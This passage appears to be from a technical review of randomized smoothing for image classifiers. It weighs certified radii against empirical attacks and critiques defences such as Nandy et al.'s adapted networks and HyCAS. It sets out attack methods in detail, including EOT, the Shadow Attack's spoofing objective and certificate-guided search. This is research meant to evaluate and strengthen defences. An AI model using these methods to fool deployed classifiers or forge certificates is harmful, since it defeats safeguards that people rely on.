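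When the vote is large, EOT with enough samples attacks almost the same classifier as the one in use. This fits the finding that the classifier was equally robust to PGD with fixed and fresh noise. But at five votes, the model still predicts a clear advantage from knowing the noise, while Lucas and colleagues saw none.

Two things limit how far these numbers apply to Gaussian smoothing. Däubener and Fischer analyse networks that average their outputs, and say their results probably extend to a vote over labels but don't cover it directly. The second limit is that the value of $v$ comes from diffusion-based purification and may be much larger for smoothing. If $v$ were 100, an attacker who knew all 100 noise vectors would change the scores about 1.9 times as fast as one using EOT with 128 samples. The defender would need several thousand votes before the exact noise draw stopped mattering,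 and the attacker would need a similar number of samples to follow the true gradient closely.

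## How the certificates and the attack results fit together

An attack contradicts a certificate only if it changes an image's label with a perturbation smaller than that image's certified radius. The targeted attacks on smoothed CIFAR-10 networks allowed much larger perturbations, so the attack results and the certificates can both be correct.

### When an attack would contradict a certificate

At σ = 0.25, Gao and colleagues' targeted attack could produce perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, while the largest certified radius at this noise level is 0.95. Even if the attack's changes to pixel values had been spread uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, instead of concentrated near those limits, the norm would have been about 1.0. The perturbations therefore probably lay outside every certified ball.

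An attack with a smaller perturbation budget would test the certificates. A perturbation of at most 2/255 per colour value has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 0.43, so it cannot change the label of any image with a certified radius of 0.5.

The same conversion turns ℓ2 certificates into a minimum accuracy under any ℓ∞ attack within a given budget. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) lists the certified accuracy of several CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.50, for ℓ2 radii in steps of 0.25. The table matches each ℓ∞ budget with the smallest listed radius that covers it.

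| ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 norm | Radius used | Guaranteed accuracy, noise training | Guaranteed accuracy, SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 20.8% | 37.6% |
| 6/255 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 3.4% | 22.4% |

If an attack at 8/255 left the SmoothAdv network with only 15% accuracy, hundreds of its certificates would have to be false. For the network trained with plain noise, the attack would show that some certificates were false only if accuracy fell below 3.4%.

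The attack results contradict the certificates only if there are also enough votes to show that $g$ itself has changed its label, and more such changes than the few false certificates that sampling error allows.

### Attacks just beyond the certified radius

In the ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, PGD succeeded within 1.5$R$ for 17% of the certified images and within 2$R$ for 53%. They certified these images with α = 0.01 instead of the usual 0.001, which makes $R$ slightly larger.

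These rates are far below those of an ideal attack on a linear classifier. If the boundary were flat and perpendicular to the attack, a label that starts with 90% of the vote would fall to 26% at 1.5$R$ and 10% at 2$R$.

Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 2$R$ can still be invisible. For an ImageNet image with a certified radius of 0.5, 2$R$ is 1.0. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, a perturbation of this norm shifts each value by about two thirds of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of the same norm shifts each value by about 4.6 steps.

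For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the certificates and Salman and colleagues' attack place the true robust accuracy of the noise-trained classifiers within a range of only 15 points. The range is much wider for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, which makes it hard to compare smoothing with adversarial training.

### Giving an adversarially trained network a certificate

Nandy and colleagues write that smoothed classifiers are much less robust to attacks than adversarially trained networks, which have no certificate. They try to combine the strengths of both by smoothing an adversarially trained network.

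Smoothing such a network directly works badly because it has never seen heavy Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.50, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks was only 13.8% accurate, barely better than guessing. Nandy and colleagues adapt it through its batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using means and variances recorded during training. Noise shifts the internal values, so the recorded statistics no longer fit. The method has four steps:

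1. Choose a noise level for the test image with a procedure called Auto-Noise.
2. Add noise at this level to a set of clean images, run them through the network and measure the mean $\mu_t$ in each normalisation layer.
3. Combine it with the mean from training, $\mu_T$, as $\bar\mu=\rho\mu_t+(1-\rho)\mu_T$, where ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. Treat the spread of the values in the same way.
4. Smooth the adapted network and certify the image as usual.

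The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The rows without adaptation use σ = 0.50 for every image.

| Network | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 62.1% | 40.4% | 20.8% | 0% |
| SmoothAdv | 57.6% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 13.8% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, adapted, with Auto-Noise | 70.8% | 50.6% | 32.5% | 8.3% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 30.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% | 0% |
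| ℓ2 adversarial training, adapted, with Auto-Noise | 62.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 24.7% |

The adapted ℓ2 network beats SmoothAdv at every radius shown, but the comparison is uneven. Auto-Noise lets σ vary from image to image, and the radius theorem covers this only if σ stays constant near the image. Auto-Noise alone raised the noise-trained network's result at radius 0.5 from 40.4% to 60.2%, so much of the apparent gain may come from the choice of noise level rather than adversarial training.

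Nandy and colleagues also say that their method leaves the network's empirical robustness unchanged, because the defender applies it only at inference. But this robustness is that of the original network, which classifies an image once without noise, while the certificate applies to the adapted network's vote over noisy copies. The two can give different labels, so an image may have a large certified radius under the vote even though a tiny perturbation fools the network without noise. A defender who wants both properties has to attack and certify the same classifier.

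### HyCAS and the cost of a weak attack

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyCAS, another defence meant to combine certified and empirical robustness. HyCAS replaces each convolutional layer of a network with three parallel streams. One limits how strongly the layer can amplify a change, another applies randomly drawn filters, and the third removes fine detail from the image's internal representation. Random masks then weaken or strengthen parts of the result.

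On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, a plain smoothing baseline kept 57.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the full HyCAS network kept 70.1%. The next table lists these results alongside earlier CIFAR-10 results.

| Defence | Attack | Noise draws averaged per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255, 20 steps | Not needed | 45.8% accuracy |
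| Noise training, best σ (Salman and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.5, 20 steps | 128 | 43% to 58% accuracy |
| Noise training, σ = 0.50 (Gao and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255, 100 steps, target "truck" | 20 | 18.1% attack success |
| Smoothing baseline, σ = 0.50 (Dhar and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255, 20 steps | No averaging reported | 57.5% accuracy |
| HyCAS, σ = 0.50 (Dhar and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255, 20 steps | No averaging reported | 70.1% accuracy |

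Even the smoothing baseline scored about 12 points higher under attack than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which appears to show the opposite of what Nandy and colleagues claim, but the attacks were not equally strong. The adversarially trained network is deterministic, so PGD could follow its exact gradient. Against HyCAS, Dhar and colleagues hold the internal noise fixed while they compute a perturbation, then draw new noise to test it.

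Dhar and colleagues argue that fixing the noise keeps the gradient well defined, so HyCAS's robustness doesn't come from misleading gradients. But a perturbation computed for one draw of noise may fail on the next. In Liu and Wei's tests of diffusion-based purification, attacks that averaged over 15 draws left accuracy 18 points lower than attacks that used one. HyCAS uses a different kind of randomness, so its accuracy could fall by more or less than that, but 70.1% is probably too high an estimate of its accuracy under attack. Dhar and colleagues themselves note that attacks which average over internal noise have often defeated other randomized defences.

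Their results for partial versions of the network support the same conclusion. Adding the random filters raised accuracy under attack by 3.6 points, and adding the random masks raised it by 3.4. Together, these increases make up more than half of the 12.6-point gain over the baseline. An attack with 20 or more draws per step would show how much of that gain remains.

The step size of 20/255 that Dhar and colleagues report is also doubtful and may be a misprint. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a step that large always carries a value from one edge of the budget past the other. The final perturbation would then depend only on the last gradient, and twenty steps would do little more than one.

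Dhar and colleagues give numbers comparing HyCAS with adversarial training only for medical images. On chest X-rays, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 20-step AutoPGD, the adversarially trained network kept 74.7% accuracy, Adaptive Randomized Smoothing kept 75.1%, and HyCAS kept 88.6%. With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes AutoPGD, the figures were 74.2%, 72.8% and 86.9%. They again report no averaging over noise draws, so the two randomized defences had an advantage over adversarial training.

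The certified results need care as well. HyCAS computes an ordinary smoothing radius and also a second radius that doesn't rely on Gaussian noise. For the second, it averages the network's raw scores over the internal randomness. By design, these average scores change by at most 2 for each unit of ℓ2 distance, so the top label cannot change within

$$r=\frac{\text{highest average score}-\text{second-highest average score}}{4}.$$

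The published certification procedure returns the larger of the two radii, with the label that belongs to it. Each radius is valid for its own classifier, but the larger one doesn't automatically hold for a system that switches between them. Suppose both classifiers label an image "frog", with radii $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the image moves a distance $d$, one classifier may still return "frog" with a radius as small as $R_1-d$, while the other may have crossed its boundary and return "cat" with a radius of up to $d-R_2$. The system's answer can change when the second value exceeds the first, so its guaranteed radius is only

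$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}.$$

For example, if the radii are 0.6 and 0.4, the procedure returns 0.6, but the guarantee holds only up to 0.5. Dhar and colleagues also describe reporting both radii separately, which avoids the problem if users know which classifier gave the answer.

Another warning sign is that their table of certified accuracy lists 5.7% for Incremental Randomized Smoothing at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 6σ, and certifying it with the ordinary formula would take about seven billion noise samples, all classified the same way, but the stated number is 100,000. The certified gains listed for HyCAS over other methods may therefore be unreliable too.

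### Spoofed certificates

Other attacks use the certificate itself. A certificate means that the label stays the same near the submitted image, but not that the label is correct. The Shadow Attack from *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploits this by moving an image deep into the region of a wrong label, so that the classifier returns that label with a large, valid radius.

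The perturbation has to be long to get that far, so the attack replaces the usual limit on its norm with penalties that make it hard to notice. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, it minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big[-\log F_{\bar y}(x+\delta+\varepsilon_i)\big]+\lambda_c C(\delta)+\lambda_{tv}TV(\delta)+\lambda_s D(\delta)$$

over the perturbation δ and the wrong label $\bar y$. The first term pushes the noisy copies towards the wrong label. $C$ limits the average change in each colour channel, $TV$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and $D$ penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. The constants λ set the weight of each penalty. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker patches.

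This first term averages a separate loss for each noisy copy. That is a weakness in untargeted attacks on the vote, because an attacker who only wants to win the vote gains nothing from changing the label of copies beyond the majority. It helps here because a large radius requires nearly all copies to receive the wrong label, and the separate losses give the most weight to copies that the classifier does not yet assign that label.

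On CIFAR-10, Ghiasi and colleagues used 400 noisy copies and 300 steps for each of the nine wrong labels, then kept the best result. This required about a million gradients per image, although their tests on a few images suggest that ten steps are enough. The attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier didn't abstain. A stricter version, which changes all three colour channels by the same amount, succeeded on 98.5%.

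| σ | Mean certified radius, natural images | Mean certified radius, Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

At every noise level, the wrong labels on spoofed images had larger radii on average than the labels on natural images. Accepting only predictions with large radii would therefore do more harm than good. At σ = 0.50, the standard deviation of the radii was 0.14 for spoofed images and 0.23 for natural ones. If both sets of radii were roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 would accept about 86% of the spoofed images and only 45% of the natural ones.

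SmoothAdv didn't prevent the attack. At σ = 0.50, its mean certified radius was 0.60 for natural images and 0.65 for spoofed ones. The attack was less effective on ImageNet, where spoofed radii were about equal to natural ones at σ = 0.25 but clearly smaller at higher noise levels (0.38 for spoofed images and 0.61 for natural ones at σ = 0.50). Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, so a full search might have found larger spoofed radii.

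None of this violates the radius theorem, which requires only that the perturbation be at least $R+R'$ long, where $R$ and $R'$ are the certified radii of the original and the attacked image. With the average radii at σ = 0.50, the minimum length is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, or about 5 steps per colour value if spread evenly. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate remains technically correct.

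A user who receives an image with radius $R'$ can still conclude that if someone altered the image by less than $R'$, the classifier gives the original the same label. The Shadow Attack alters images by at least $R'$, and the user can't check the size of the alteration without the original image.

The problem extends beyond smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a defence that certifies ℓ∞ robustness by calculating how far a change can spread from layer to layer. With a budget of 8/255, its larger CIFAR-10 networks correctly labelled and certified about 29% of natural images, but mislabelled and certified about 33% of the attacked ones.

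### Using certificates to find smaller perturbations

Certificates can also speed up the search for an ordinary adversarial example. No adversarial example exists inside a certified ball, so an attacker can skip that space. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage attack based on this fact.

In the first, the attacker follows the gradient that narrows the lead of the original label. Let $G(x)$ be this lead, the average score of the top label minus that of the runner-up, and let $r_i$ be the certified radius at the current image $x_i$. In simplified form, each step is

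$$x_{i+1}=x_i-(1+\eta)\,r_i\,\frac{\nabla G(x_i)}{\|\nabla G(x_i)\|_2},$$

where η is a small positive number. The step always ends just outside the current certified ball. The full version also skips the balls around earlier images and sets a minimum and maximum step length.

Once the label changes, the certificate at the new image covers the wrong label. The attacker can therefore move back towards the original image $x_0$ by almost the full radius without losing the wrong label:

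$$x_{i+1}=x_i+(1-\eta)\,r_i\,\frac{x_0-x_i}{\|x_0-x_i\|_2}.$$

Repeating this shortens the perturbation. Suppose the boundary is flat, the image is 0.5 away from it, and η = 0.1. With exact vote shares, the first step has length 0.55 and lands 0.05 beyond the boundary. The next step moves back by 0.045, which leaves a perturbation of length 0.505, just above the minimum of 0.5. PGD with steps of 0.05 would need about eleven steps to cross the boundary. Real boundaries are curved, so the attack needs more than two steps, and it may miss a closer adversarial example with another label.

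Cullen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the wrong label has a non-zero certified radius, so an abstention is not enough. They assume the attacker knows σ and can compute gradients through the vote, which they replace with a smooth approximation for this purpose. They tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using an 18-layer network at two noise levels for the main smoothing experiments. Overall, they report that it found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation length by more than 10%.

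A 10% reduction is useful but modest, and no attack can succeed below the certified radius. The method also gives defenders a better measure of how tight their certificates are, because the shortest successful perturbation is an upper bound on the true radius. Cohen and colleagues reported success rates for their own attack on a certified model at 1.5$R$ and 2$R$, although Cullen and colleagues say they gave no such figures.

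Cullen and colleagues conclude that defenders should keep certificates and vote shares secret. Secrecy could help against an attacker who can only send queries, but not against white-box attackers, who can add noise to any image, count the votes and compute the radius themselves. The results are therefore a reason not to publish radii through a public service, but they don't show that certifying a model makes it easier to attack.

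### Is the guarantee enough?

People who defend certification point out that the guarantee has held for the norm, radius and error probability it specifies. Neither the Shadow Attack nor the certificate-guided search produces a counterexample. Sun and colleagues cite the unreliability of heuristic defences as a reason for their work, and the long record of broken defences supports them.

Critics object that attackers don't have to stay inside an ℓ2 ball. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), in a later revision, cites the Shadow Attack as a sign that certificates don't capture all realistic attacks. It also argues that a certificate holds only for the original input, so its value for unseen data is unclear. This second objection goes too far, because a defender can certify any image that arrives, though certified accuracy on a test set only estimates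 how often the classifier will be both right and robust on new images.

Cullen and colleagues are more concerned that calling a model "certified" gives non-experts a false sense of security, since an adversarial example can have a certificate too.

Both groups accept the theorem but disagree about whether small ℓ2 perturbations are a good enough model of what attackers do. An attacker who can edit an image freely has no reason to stay within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The noise-trained network's guaranteed accuracy is also only 3.4% at the usual ℓ∞ budget, which supports critics of the ℓ2 model. But Carlini and Wagner typically needed less than 0.5 to fool an undefended network, so a certificate at this radius rules out a real and easy attack.

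The criticism matters most when a system presents the radius as a sign that a label is correct, because the Shadow Attack can give a wrong label a larger radius than a right one. It matters much less when researchers use certified accuracy to compare defences, because they measure it on unaltered test images with known labels and count a misclassified image as a failure, however large its radius.
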